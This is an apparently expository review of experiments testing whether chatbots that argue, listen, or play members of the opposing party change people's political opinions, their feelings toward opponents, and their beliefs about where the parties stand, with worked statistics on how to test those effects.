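- a single message tailored to the participant's background and politics
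- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which the model asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change, with instructions not to introduce new arguments

Participants with neutral views had no position to argue against, so the software in the education experiment chose a side for them at random. In the immigration experiment, a programming error gave every neutral participant arguments for more immigration.

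In Argyle and colleagues' experiment, the two messages and the direct conversation had similar effects, and the motivational interview often had the weakest. The researchers had expected the interview to persuade most and the generic message to persuade least. Seven of the eight combinations of strategy and issue changed attitudes significantly, typically by 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups. The exception was the interview on immigration. People also became more willing, by a similar amount, to vote for a candidate who held the position the model had argued for.

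Reciprocity rose significantly in only two of the eight combinations, the direct conversation and the interview about education. Argyle and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model often appealed to tolerance of diversity when it discussed schools, and so argued for respecting other views as well as for its position on schools. If so, people came to respect their opponents more because the model argued for it, not because they had moved closer to them on schools.

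The explanation is probably incomplete. Argyle and colleagues compared summaries of the model's arguments and found much the same content across the four strategies. The single messages about education presumably appealed to tolerance too, but they did not increase reciprocity. In the interview, the model was supposed to work with whatever the participant brought up. Perhaps an appeal to tolerance works only when people have to respond to it. Or perhaps being asked for their opinion makes people more generous toward opponents, but not on a subject as heated as immigration.

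The lack of an increase in the other six combinations is weak evidence that feelings don't follow opinions. Suppose that they do, and that each point of attitude change raises reciprocity by half a point on its 100-point scale. A person whose attitude moved 3 points would then gain 1.5 points of reciprocity. Each treatment group had about 310 people and the combined control groups about 620. If reciprocity scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between a treatment group and the controls would extend about 2.7 points in each direction, so the experiment would usually miss a gain of 1.5. Argyle and colleagues also measured reciprocity only after the chat, which makes the reciprocity estimates less precise than those for attitudes.

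The results therefore rule out a large gain in respect from a small change of opinion, but they do not rule out a small gain in proportion to that change. Argyle and colleagues conclude that persuasion is probably not enough to cure affective polarization. They may be right, but they did not ask participants how warmly they felt toward either party.

### More respect without changed opinions

The earlier experiment by Argyle and colleagues had the opposite result. In October 2022, 1,574 people discussed gun regulation with an opponent, some with the help of an AI assistant that ran on GPT-3. At every other turn, the assistant suggested three ways to reword the message its user had just typed. One restated the partner's point to show understanding, one acknowledged the partner's right to a different view, and one was simply more polite. Users could send any of these, edit them or keep the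 original. They accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

Their partners saw only the messages the writers sent. In conversations with at least one suggestion, partners scored 2.5 percentage points higher on reciprocity than people in equally long conversations without an assistant. In conversations that lasted long enough for four suggestions, the difference was about 6 points. People who used the assistant gained about as much on reciprocity as their partners but did not rate the conversation as any better.

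Opinions about gun regulation shifted slightly during the conversations, but no more with the assistant than without it. Every participant talked to an opponent, so the comparison isolates the effect of the assistant's rewording. According to an automated analysis, the rewording changed the tone of the messages but not their topics.

The 6-point figure is less certain than the 2.5-point one because only 44% of participants were in conversations that ran to the planned length. Comparing them with people in equally long unassisted conversations is fair only if the suggestions did not affect who stayed. Argyle and colleagues report several checks that support this assumption.

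In the gun experiment, the courteous messages came from a real opponent, so people could reasonably learn from them that someone on the other side was prepared to listen. A chatbot's courtesy is no evidence about how gun owners behave, so the two papers may not support the general conclusion that arguments change opinions and courtesy changes respect.

### Polite and blunt chatbots

Hruschka and Appel tested whether the way a chatbot argues matters, in experiments where participants knew they were arguing with an AI. A blunt version of the chatbot had instructions to avoid hedges and acknowledgements and to use wording that people tend to hear as closed-minded. A receptive version hedged its claims, acknowledged the participant's points and avoided flat contradiction. A third version did the same and also practised active listening, mostly by asking about the participant's view.

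The blunt and listening chatbots moderated opinions equally but had very different effects on feelings toward people who disagree. The table combines the experiments with 508 and 527 participants and shows each difference in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more moderate opinions or better feelings.

| Outcome | Listening vs control | Blunt vs control | Listening vs blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
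| Moderation of own view | 0.27 | 0.28 | No clear difference |
| Warmth toward people who disagree | 0.23 | About −0.32 (calculated) | 0.55 |
| Trait ratings of people who disagree | 0.31 | About 0 (calculated) | 0.31 |

The difference of 0.55 in warmth is the largest in the table, but on its own it can't show whether the listening chatbot warmed people or the blunt one cooled them. Hruschka and Appel do not report the combined comparison between the blunt chatbot and the control. It can be estimated by subtraction, because the other two comparisons both involve the listening chatbot:

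blunt vs control = (listening vs control) − (listening vs blunt) = 0.23 − 0.55 = −0.32

If the groups were about the same size, the 95% interval for this estimate is roughly −0.48 to −0.16. So both effects occurred, and the blunt chatbot's cooling effect accounts for more than half of the gap. Hruschka and Appel likewise warn that unreceptive chatbots could increase polarization compared with a control group.

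The same subtraction gives zero for trait ratings. The blunt chatbot seems to have made people feel colder toward opponents without making them think worse of opponents' character, while the listening chatbot improved both. This may be because a feeling thermometer picks up irritation more easily than a question about whether someone is intelligent does, but the experiments did not test this.

Hruschka and Appel saw no difference in the first experiment between the chatbot that was only receptive and the one that also practised active listening, so the second experiment left out the simpler version. People who talked with the simpler version felt no warmer toward opponents than the control group did (−0.01, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.24), and the 0.21 improvement in their trait ratings could be chance. They did feel 0.55 standard deviations warmer than people who talked with the blunt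 chatbot. Polite disagreement may therefore only prevent the damage that blunt disagreement does, while the active listener's questions produce the warming, but the interval is too wide to be sure.

These experiments provide better evidence than the immigration experiment that opinions and feelings can move separately. The immigration result depends on not detecting a change, which might have been too small to detect. Here, two chatbots moderated opinions by the same amount, but one left people warmer toward opponents and the other left them colder, so the change in opinion can't explain the difference in feelings. An operator who cares only about changing opinions would have no reason to prefer the listening chatbot.

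The effect on feelings toward people was about a fifth as large as the effect on feelings toward the chatbot. Compared with the blunt chatbot, the listening one made participants 1.35 standard deviations more willing to talk with the same AI again, and 0.29 more willing to talk with a human who disagreed with them. A pleasant mood is unlikely to explain the effect on feelings toward people, at least in the comparison with the control group, whose chat was also pleasant.

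### When the argument is about a group of people

Opinions and feelings are more likely to change together when the policy concerns the people participants are asked about. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had 1,108 Americans talk with an AI about either undocumented immigration or smartphones. The immigration conversations followed deep canvassing and encouraged people to imagine someone else's experiences.

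Immediately afterwards, prejudice against undocumented immigrants was 0.12 standard deviations lower than in the smartphone group, and support for policies that favour immigrants was 0.14 higher. *Deep canvassing using AI*, an earlier version of the paper, reports nearly identical effects with 1,111 participants. These effects are small, since a difference of 0.12 means the average person in the treatment group was less prejudiced than about 55% of the smartphone group. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.6 points lower on a 0-to-100 scale.

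The transcripts suggest why both outcomes changed. The best predictor of change was a sequence in which the AI asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant admitted having none, and the AI told the story of a specific immigrant. Exchanges of information did not predict change. The link between the sequence and change is a correlation within the treatment group, and people who readily admit to a lack of experience may be more likely to change. But such a story could affect both outcomes, since it describes what an immigrant is like and gives a reason to support a more generous policy.

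The poor result for deep canvassing in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* does not contradict this. The study did not measure prejudice, and many of the positions in it do not concern a group of people whose stories a chatbot could tell.

Prejudice against immigrants also differs from hostility toward political opponents. Someone who hears about an immigrant's hardships might feel more sympathy for immigrants and more anger at voters who want to deport them, but only the anger would add to affective polarization.

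### Defending one's own view or attacking it

In most persuasion experiments, participants defend their own view against a chatbot. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) had some participants argue against their own view instead. Participants imagined a party where an outspoken acquaintance, played by GPT-5.1, gives an opinion on an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling, and they had to argue the opposite. Some defended what they believed, while others had to attack it because the chatbot had taken their side.

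Research on classroom debates suggested that attacking one's own view would reduce polarization more, because people tend to be persuaded by arguments they think of themselves. Zhu and colleagues predicted the same for feelings toward opponents. They measured what they call affective differentiation, the gap between how favourably people rate those who agree with them on an issue and those who disagree. Like the difference between party thermometer ratings, this gap can shrink because people rate their own side lower.

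Contrary to the prediction, the gap shrank more among people who defended their own view, by 0.21 standard deviations, and they also moved further toward the opposing position, by 0.20. This is probably because they heard the opposing arguments, while the others heard a fluent AI argue for what they already believed. The others also understood the opposing side less than people who had written an essay against their own view without AI, by 0.53 standard deviations.

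Opinions and feelings moved together by almost the same amount. Zhu and colleagues tested whether one caused the other with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Only 15% of the advantage in feelings, or about 0.03 of the 0.21 standard deviations, was consistent with a path through changed opinions.

The 15% is a rough estimate. Random error in people's opinion ratings would make the share look smaller than it is. Anything that affects both opinions and feelings, such as how seriously someone took the task, could make it look larger. Still, the true share would have to be several times larger than 15% for changed opinions to be the main cause of changed feelings.

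Zhu and colleagues compared an adversarial chatbot that tried to win with a collaborative one that looked for common ground. Among people who defended their own view, the two versions changed feelings toward opponents about equally, which differs from what Hruschka and Appel found in the same situation. The collaborative version did better only among people who attacked their own view, by 0.26 standard deviations.

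The adversarial chatbot may have been less unpleasant than the blunt one. It used phrases such as "No offense, but..." and ended by commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments. The imaginary party may also have made the hostility feel like part of a game. To test this, researchers would need to use the same blunt wording in both settings.

Two problems limit what the experiment can show about chatbots in general. Only 58 people wrote essays without an AI, compared with 469 who talked with one, so the comparison is imprecise. Among people defending their own view, the chatbot improved feelings by 0.33 standard deviations more than the essay did, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.058). Also, 17% of the people assigned to argue against their own view did not, which probably made that condition look less effective than it would have if everyone had complied.

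Better feelings toward opponents also did not lead to stronger support for democratic norms. People who defended their own view against the chatbot ended with less support for these norms than people who wrote the matching essay, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. The scale may explain part of this difference, because 44% of answers were already at the maximum before the task and could only stay the same or fall.

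### What happens when people talk to each other

Conversations between humans can change feelings without changing opinions. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats and Republicans for video calls. In their first experiment, 478 people talked in pairs for about 12 minutes about what a perfect day would look like. Some pairs learned beforehand that their partner supported the other party, and the rest received no such information.

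People who knew their partner's party felt 9 degrees warmer toward the other party's voters afterwards than those who did not know (d = 0.34). Their warmth toward their own party did not change, so affective polarization fell because they felt warmer toward the other party's voters. They became no more likely to hold the other party's policy views.

The design is an unusually clean test of group cues (information about which group someone belongs to), because participants in both conditions had a pleasant talk with an opponent about the same subject. Their feelings toward the other party improved only if they knew that the person they talked to belonged to it.

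The second experiment, with 338 people, added political conversations. Some pairs discussed what they liked about their own party, and others discussed what they disliked about the other one. Talking about a perfect day again made people warmer toward the other party (d = 0.41). The political conversations had no significant effect. The groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a slight effect, but any effect was clearly smaller than that of the perfect-day conversation. People who discussed the strengths of their own party also felt much less listened to (d = −0.67). This fits the finding that a chatbot that listens warms people more than a blunt one does.

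Lira Luttges and colleagues argue that chatbots can succeed where these political conversations failed. In one of their experiments, Democrats asked a chatbot playing a Republican about environmental policy. Afterwards they rated Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 among Democrats who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. The researchers think people find political disagreement easier to take from an AI because they don't risk being judged. That may be part of the reason, but the tasks also differed. Lira Luttges and colleagues told participants to find out what Republicans think, while Santoro and Broockman asked people to explain their own loyalties to someone who did not share them. A fair comparison would give human pairs the same fact-finding task.

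### Content, style or group cues

If changed opinions were the main cause of changed feelings, the blunt chatbot should have improved people's feelings toward their opponents as much as the listening one did. Other possible causes are what a chatbot says about those opponents, how it treats the user, and whom it appears to represent.

Content about a group, style and group cues all have some support. The first includes an immigrant's story and a Republican chatbot's account of what Republicans think. Lira Luttges and colleagues had an AI rate their transcripts and found that the chatbots playing opponents differed from the control chatbots more in how far they contradicted stereotypes than in how friendly they were. Style made the difference in the gun conversations and in Hruschka and Appel's experiments, and group cues did in the perfect-day calls, where nothing else varied.

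Most of these cases could be explained if people revise their feelings toward opponents when a conversation gives them evidence about what opponents are like. A courteous message from someone who wants looser gun laws provides such evidence, as does a pleasant call with a known Republican. A generic message about border spending does not, even if it changes the reader's mind. Argyle and colleagues deliberately kept explicit group cues out of their persuasive messages, so on this explanation we would expect those messages to change reciprocity little.

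The listening chatbot's effect is harder to explain this way. People who talked to it felt warmer toward those who disagreed with them, even though it was labelled as an AI and claimed no party, and so offered no evidence about any real opponent. They may have treated it as an example of the other side because it made that side's arguments. Alternatively, being listened to may make people more generous toward everyone.

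These two explanations predict different results for a chatbot that asks about a person's political views and listens carefully but never argues back. If people warmed toward opponents because they treated the original chatbot as a representative of the other side, this one should have little effect on those feelings, because it doesn't argue for the other side. If they warmed because the chatbot listened to them, this one should improve their feelings about as much as the original did, without changing their opinions.

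## Where people think the two parties stand

People have beliefs about what Democrats and Republicans think, in addition to their own opinions and feelings. These beliefs may affect how warmly they feel toward opponents, since someone who learns that the other side wants something reasonable has one less reason to dislike that side. Unlike feelings, these beliefs can be wrong, and researchers can measure the error by surveying the party's members.

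### Measuring the perceived gap

Researchers ask participants how Democrats and Republicans would each answer a question, then make two calculations from the guesses:

perceived issue polarization = |where a person places one party − where they place the other|

perceived distance = |the person's own position − where they place a party's members|

Suppose another participant, Nora, is at 80 on a 0-to-100 scale. She places her own party at 75 and the other party at 20. The table shows what happens if she revises her view of one party.

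| | Before | She moves the other party | She moves her own party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own position | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Where she places her own party | 75 | 75 | **63** |
| Where she places the other party | 20 | **32** | 20 |
| Perceived issue polarization | 55 | 43 | 43 |
| Perceived distance from her own party | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| Perceived distance from the other party | 60 | 48 | 60 |

Either revision shrinks the gap she perceives from 55 to 43 and leaves her own view at 80. But revising her estimate of the other party makes her opponents seem closer to her, while revising her estimate of her own party makes her allies seem further away.

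Perceived distance can also shrink because a person's own view changes, as Ruth's did when a chatbot persuaded her. The perceived gap does not depend on the person's own view.

Neither formula includes the parties' real positions, so neither shows whether Nora's estimate became more accurate. If the real gap is 43 points, she has corrected an overestimate, but if it is 55, she was right before and is now 12 points off.

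### What people get wrong

Some beliefs about the other party are very inaccurate. In the two studies reported in *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy*, Democrats and Republicans rated how much they valued features of democracy such as elections without fraud. Both parties averaged about 90 out of 100, and their averages differed by less than 2 points. Yet Democrats guessed that their own party valued these features more than Republicans did, by 32 points in one study and 39 in the other. Republicans also thought their own party valued these features more.

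People can also misjudge the public as a whole. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* reports a survey of 6,119 Americans. Democrats, Republicans and independents all guessed that less than half the country worried about climate change or supported various climate policies, when the true figures were much higher. This kind of error need not affect the perceived gap between the parties, because someone who places both 20 points too low still gets the difference right.

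People who identify more strongly with a party perceive larger differences between the parties, according to research summarized in *Seeing Red*.

### An opponent who agrees and an ally who disagrees

Kim and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can shrink the perceived gap by surprising people. They theorize that people expect allies to agree with them and opponents to disagree, so they learn nothing from an opponent who disagrees. But an opponent who agrees, or an ally who disagrees, may make them reconsider how closely party and opinion go together.

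This is hard to test with human pairs because a person's party and opinions usually match. A chatbot can be given any combination of the two. In September 2025, Kim and colleagues had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each talk with one of four versions of a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The chatbot represented either the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. This is a 2×2 design, meaning it combines two factors with two values each.

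Participants chose the issue that mattered most to their vote from a list including abortion, immigration and gun policy. About 40% chose the economy. They explained their position in at least 100 characters, and GPT-4.1 condensed the explanation into one sentence beginning "I believe", which they could correct. They then rated how much they agreed with the sentence and guessed how Democrats and Republicans would rate it.

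The chatbot opened the conversation by stating its party and its stance. A Republican chatbot that agreed with the participant, for example, began, "From the viewpoint of many Republicans, I agree with you." Participants could reply up to three times before answering the same questions again.

The table shows how each group differed afterwards from people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them. All figures are in points, and bold figures are statistically significant.

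| Outcome | Average before the chat | Own party, disagreed | Other party, agreed | Other party, disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward own party | 74.1 | **−2.3** | **−1.0** | −0.7 |
| Warmth toward other party | 26.6 | 0.9 | **4.3** | **2.3** |
| Affective polarization | 47.5 | **−3.12** | **−5.29** | **−3.02** |
| Perceived distance from own party | 13.0 | **5.4** | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Perceived distance from other party | 54.9 | **−2.2** | **−11.3** | −1.4 |
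| Perceived issue polarization | 49.5 | **−4.62** | **−9.64** | −0.9 |
| Attitude polarization | (a change score) | −1.4 | 1.1 | −0.7 |

The agreeing opponent had the largest effects, cutting the perceived gap by about a fifth and affective polarization by about a ninth. In that condition, the perceived gap shrank because people saw the other party as closer to their own position. With the disagreeing ally, it shrank mostly because people saw their own party as further away, as Nora does when she moves her own party. The changes in warmth follow the same pattern.

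Kim and colleagues detected no effect on how extreme participants' own positions were, but the 95% intervals include changes of 2 or 3 points.

The results for the disagreeing opponent only partly fit the theory. As predicted, this chatbot had no detectable effect on the perceived gap between the parties. But people who talked to it also felt warmer toward the other party, even though its disagreement should not have surprised them. Perhaps they expected hostility and were surprised that it was polite.

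#### Was it the surprise?

Kim and colleagues instructed all four chatbots to be respectful. They also told the two disagreeing ones to correct people's tendency to overestimate how much they agree with their own party and underestimate how much they agree with the other one. They added this instruction because the model was otherwise too accommodating. The disagreeing ally may therefore have shrunk the perceived gap not just by disagreeing, but also by telling people that the parties overlap.

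The instruction can't explain the main result, however. The agreeing opponent shrank the perceived gap most, even though it didn't have the instruction. The disagreeing opponent did have it and made no clear difference to the gap.

People may have just believed the chatbot, which is a simpler explanation than surprise. Being told that many Republicans agree with a statement is a reason to place Republicans higher on the scale, even without a conversation. Comparing the chat with a written version of that single sentence would show how much the conversation added.

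Many participants also misread the chatbot's stance. Only 54% of those with a disagreeing ally said afterwards that it had mostly disagreed with them, as did 63% of those with a disagreeing opponent, while 81% of those with an agreeing opponent said it had mostly agreed. Among the 1,456 people who read the stance as intended, the agreeing opponent had a larger effect on the perceived gap, at 11.4 points. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that their main estimates understate the effects.

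That is doubtful for the disagreeing ally, whose effect on the perceived gap was slightly smaller in this subset (4.1 points). The comparison is also less trustworthy than the original. People who notice polite disagreement may differ from people who miss it, so the groups are no longer alike in the way random assignment made them.

#### What an agreeable ally does

The experiment had no neutral group, so part of each effect could come from the agreeable ally making people more polarized. A supplementary analysis by Kim and colleagues suggests this happened. It estimates how much each group changed from before the chat to after it. The next table gives these changes in points. The figures for the last three groups were calculated from the published estimates.

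| Chatbot | Affective polarization | Perceived issue polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, agreed | +1.8 | +1.7 |
| Own party, disagreed | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Other party, agreed | −3.0 | −8.2 |
| Other party, disagreed | −0.9 | +0.2 |

After people talked with the agreeable ally, the 1.8-point rise in their affective polarization was statistically significant, while the rise in the gap they perceived between the parties just missed significance. In this analysis, the disagreeing ally reduced affective polarization by 2.7 points relative to the agreeable one, but nearly two-thirds of that difference comes from the rise in the agreeable ally's group. The agreeing opponent's effect on the perceived gap depends much less on a rise in the comparison group, since people who talked with that opponent placed the parties about 8 points closer together than they had before.

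These before-and-after changes are not treatment effects either, because people's answers may drift when they see a question twice. The original comparison is useful for estimating what would happen if people swapped an agreeable ally for a surprising partner, but it can't show whether a surprising partner is better than no political conversation at all.

#### Who was affected, and for how long

The disagreeing ally's effect on the perceived gap was 7.1 points among people who discussed something other than the economy. Among those who discussed the economy it was 0.9 points, which could be chance. The agreeing opponent shrank the gap on both kinds of topic (10.6 and 8.3 points) and in both parties (10.2 points among Democrats and 9.1 among Republicans). The disagreeing ally reduced affective polarization by 5.1 points among Democrats but had no clear effect among Republicans. Kim and colleagues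 did not plan these comparisons in advance, so the results need to be replicated.

On a five-point scale, people rated their satisfaction with the chat 0.8 points lower with the disagreeing ally than with the agreeing one, and 0.3 points lower with the agreeing opponent. Trust in AI was also lower in all three groups than in the comparison group. Participants were also less willing to have further political discussions, but they were asked about discussions with the group their chatbot represented. People who had met an opponent were rating future talks with opponents, while the comparison group was rating talks with allies, so some of that difference probably existed before the chat.

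None of the chatbots detectably changed people's support for political violence or for undemocratic tactics by their own party. Support was already low, with most answers below 20 out of 100, so it had little room to fall.

In a follow-up survey of 1,627 of the participants at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects were gone. The exception was that people who had talked with the disagreeing ally still placed their own party 3.9 points further from their own view than the comparison group did.

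In the follow-up, the perceived gap was still 3.6 points smaller for the agreeing opponent, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 6.7. That would normally count as significant, but with 21 comparisons, one or two are likely to look significant by chance. After correction for this, the effect was no longer significant. The result suggests only that a third of the initial effect may have lasted.

### Learning about the other party from a chatbot

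Kim and colleagues asked each participant about a different sentence, and nobody surveyed the parties about all those sentences. So the experiment can't show whether people's guesses became more accurate. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured accuracy directly in one of the five studies in their 2026 paper. The five studies had 3,960 participants in total.

In that study, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans rated six statements about green consumer habits from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was "I would describe myself as environmentally responsible." Participants also guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. They then questioned GPT-4o, which played a member of that party, about environmental policy for ten minutes and guessed again.

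Democrats guessed that Republicans would average 2.16, which would mean that Republicans rejected most of the statements. Republicans actually averaged 3.73, on the green side of the midpoint. Republicans' guess about Democrats was much closer, at 3.96 when the real average was 4.15.

After the chat, the average participant's guess was 0.39 points closer to the truth. Democrats improved by 0.63 points and Republicans by 0.16. The study had no control group, so part of the change may come from thinking about the questions a second time, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large improvement among Democrats.

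The benchmark for these guesses is also only what 500 people in an online survey said about themselves. Republicans who join such surveys may be greener than other Republicans, and most people want to seem environmentally responsible. The parties may disagree more about environmental laws than about shopping habits, so Democrats' guesses were perhaps less wrong about policy than these figures suggest.

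### How an exaggerating chatbot can still improve accuracy

The chatbots exaggerated the gap between the parties. The Republican chatbot was less green than real Republicans, and the Democratic chatbot was greener than real Democrats. To score each chatbot, Lira Luttges and colleagues gave it the six statements and averaged its possible answers, weighted by how likely it was to give each one. A chatbot with an even chance of answering 3 or 4, for example, would score 3.5.

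A learner can still gain from such a chatbot. Suppose someone moves part of the way from their old guess to the chatbot's position:

new guess = old guess + *w* × (chatbot's position − old guess)

The weight *w* is 0 if they ignore the chatbot and 1 if they adopt its position completely. The next table applies this to the average guesses, with errors calculated before rounding.

| | Democrats guessing about Republicans | Republicans guessing about Democrats |
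|---|---|---|
| Average guess before the chat | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| Chatbot's position | 3.08 | 4.58 |
| Party's real average | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| Error before the chat | 1.57 | 0.19 |
| Error if *w* = 1 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

For Democrats, the chatbot's position lies between their guess and the truth, so any move toward it reduces their error. Moving halfway (*w* = 0.5) would bring their guess to 2.62 and cut their error to 1.11.

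For Republicans, the truth lies between their initial guess and the chatbot's position. As *w* increases, their guess moves closer to the truth, reaches it at about 0.3, and then overshoots. Above about 0.6, they end up further from the truth than they started.

But individual Republicans' guesses were less accurate than the average in the table, because some guessed too high and others too low, and these errors partly cancel out. The typical error was 0.70 points, so many Republicans would have become more accurate even by adopting the chatbot's position completely.

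The conversations may also have been less exaggerated than the questionnaire answers. An automated analysis found that only 1.5% of the chatbots' messages in this study reinforced a stereotype about the party. For example, the Republican chatbot tended to say that it wanted to protect the environment without hurting economic growth.

This benefit depends on people being less accurate than the chatbot, and they won't always be. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared language models with people on questions from a long-running American election survey. Nearly all the models exaggerated the parties' positions more than people did. On such questions, moving toward the chatbot's answer would usually make a person's guess worse.

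More capable models may not solve the problem. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) examined language models simulating real social media users' replies. The models overused partisan hashtags and emotional language, and caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. Giving the models more information about a user or using a more powerful model could make the exaggeration worse. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest basing chatbots on survey data instead, which would address the cause directly.

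### Did better guesses make people warmer?

People in the same study also felt 4.3 points warmer toward the other party after the chat, and only 1.1 points cooler toward their own. Lira Luttges and colleagues argue that correcting people's beliefs produced much of this warmth. Across the whole sample, people whose guesses were more accurate after the chat felt warmer, even after accounting for their starting points.

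The results for each party support this less clearly. Among Democrats, those whose guesses improved more also warmed more, but the correlation was weak (0.22). Among Republicans there was no correlation (−0.01). Democrats warmed by 5.1 points and Republicans by about 3.5, even though Republicans' accuracy improved only a quarter as much, so something other than better guesses must have warmed Republicans.

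In the experiment with 679 Democrats that compared a Republican chatbot with a debate about cats and dogs, a third group played the video game Space Invaders. The Space Invaders and debate groups gave Republicans almost identical warmth ratings (17.1 and 17.0), about 12 points lower than the ratings from the group that talked with the Republican chatbot. So chatting or arguing with an AI does not by itself seem to affect warmth toward Republicans.

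The 12 points may be an overestimate. After the researchers excluded 74 people for reasons such as leaving the browser tab too often, the Republican chatbot's group had 198 people, the cats-and-dogs group had 244 and the gaming group had 237. If the groups started out about equal, most of the exclusions came from the Republican chatbot's group, perhaps because people who disliked Republicans were less willing to pay attention. But even if everyone missing from that group had rated Republicans at zero, its average would have been about 23, still 6 points above the others.

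Lira Luttges and colleagues also rely on the AI ratings of their transcripts. On a 1-to-5 scale for contradicting stereotypes, chatbots playing opponents averaged 2.8 and the cats-and-dogs chatbot averaged 1.3. Part of this gap comes from the scale itself, because the AI was supposed to give a 1 to any conversation that represented no social group. A Republican chatbot that confirmed every stereotype would be a better comparison, because it would also talk about politics as a Republican but would leave people's beliefs uncorrected.

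### Choosing to meet a real opponent

Many people avoid political conversations with the other side, and Lira Luttges and colleagues measured how strongly they do so. They offered 608 people a choice between a three-minute chat about immigration with an opponent and some time writing about their own death. After each choice, the software adjusted the length of the writing task until the two options seemed equally unpleasant. Participants then had to do whichever they had chosen last.

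On average, participants found a chat with a human opponent as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.1 minutes for a chat with an AI playing an opponent. Most of this difference comes from a minority with very strong feelings. The medians were 3.4 and 3.0 minutes. The typical participant found talking with an opponent about as unpleasant as thinking about death for the same length of time, whether the opponent was a human or an AI.

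In another experiment, 1,069 people talked for five minutes with either a chatbot playing a political opponent or the cats-and-dogs chatbot. They then chose between three minutes with a real opponent and three minutes of writing about death. After the political chat, 67% chose the opponent, compared with 61% after the chat about pets.

The increase of 6 percentage points is modest, and the lower end of its 95% interval is close to zero. It is still stronger evidence than another thermometer rating, because people had to go through with their choice. The effect was clearer among Republicans than among Democrats, but the difference between the parties could be due to chance.

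Lira Luttges and colleagues describe their method as asking a chatbot to represent a typical opponent, without designing it to defy stereotypes. That is true of the ten-minute studies, but for this experiment and the next one they rewrote the instructions. They told the chatbot to be warm and funny, emphasize shared values, acknowledge what was reasonable about the other side and admit where its own side was wrong. These changes may have made the chatbot more effective, but they also made it much more agreeable than the opponents most people will meet. Someone who chooses a real conversation because of such a chat could be disappointed.

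The final study tested whether the warmth would last. Among 1,104 Democrats, five minutes with the friendlier Republican chatbot raised warmth toward Republicans by 9.8 points compared with the pet chat. A week later the difference was 1.0 point, which could be chance. An analysis that ranked people's ratings instead of averaging them did find a remaining effect, about a fifth of the original size.

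### When the gap is real

Kim and colleagues treat a smaller perceived gap between the parties as a good result, and it usually is when people exaggerate the gap. But the parties do disagree, and a voter who underestimates the gap may conclude that it hardly matters who wins.

The size of the real gap between the parties depends on the question asked. In the survey reported in *A political spectrograph*, only 7 of 231 Republicans placed themselves left of centre, and only 10 of 392 Democrats placed themselves right of it. The parties overlapped more on specific policies, because Democrats were consistently liberal but Republicans were only weakly conservative. A chatbot that said the parties overlap would be right about many policies but wrong about how people label themselves.

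*Putting Within-Country Political Differences in (Global) Perspective* compares Americans with people in nearly 40 other countries and finds that Democrats and Republicans resemble each other more than they resemble people elsewhere. That may be a good reason for Americans to feel less alien to one another, but it is less useful for deciding how to vote, since voters choose between these two parties.

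In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, random assignment determined what the chatbot said about its party, regardless of the polls. If a Republican who wanted to ban abortion without exception was assigned a Democratic chatbot that agreed, it would begin by saying that it agreed from the viewpoint of many Democrats, although very few Democrats want such a ban. Participants were somewhat sceptical and rated both surprising chatbots below the midpoint for how accurately they represented their party, but they still revised their guesses. The method could therefore create false beliefs as easily as it corrects them.

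A true claim about "many" members of a party can mislead people about the party's average. Suppose 30% of Republicans would rate a statement at 90 and the other 70% would rate it at 20. Many Republicans agree with it, but their average rating is only 41. Someone who hears from one of the 30% should learn that Republicans' views vary more than expected, but the survey asks for only one number per party, so they may raise that number too far.

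In the study of green habits, learning Democrats' actual views should make Republicans see a wider gap between the parties. Republicans averaged 3.73 and guessed 3.96 for Democrats, a difference of 0.23 points, when the real difference was 0.42. Lira Luttges and colleagues would count that change as an improvement in accuracy, but it would look like a failure on a measure of perceived issue polarization.

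## How to test whether persuasion and polarization moved separately

Kim and colleagues found that people changed how they felt about the parties, and how far apart they thought the parties stood, without detectably changing their own positions. They conclude that "reducing polarization need not require persuasion". Researchers often reason this way, but a statistically significant effect on only one of two outcomes doesn't show that they moved separately, because the effect that missed significance can be almost as large as the other.

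Showing that feelings changed more than opinions requires a test of the difference between the two effects. A claim that opinions did not change needs evidence that any change was too small to matter.

### Testing the difference between two effects

Suppose an experiment has 300 people in each group and measures two outcomes in standard deviations. A positive number means a change in the direction the researchers expected.

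| Outcome | Effect | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward opponents | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Persuasion | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.26 |

The effect on warmth is significant and the effect on persuasion is not. The difference between them is 0.10, and its standard error is:

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × *r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two outcomes among people in the same group. It matters because the same people answered both questions, so an unlucky draw of participants can push both estimates the same way. If *r* is 0.3, the standard error is about 0.095 and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.29. Because that interval includes zero, the experiment provides no good evidence that warmth changed more than opinions did.

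With 1,200 people per group, every standard error would halve. If the estimates stayed the same, both effects and the difference between them (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.19) would then be significant.

Researchers can get the same answer without the formula. They convert each person's two answers to standard deviation units, subtract one from the other, and compare these differences between the treatment and control groups.

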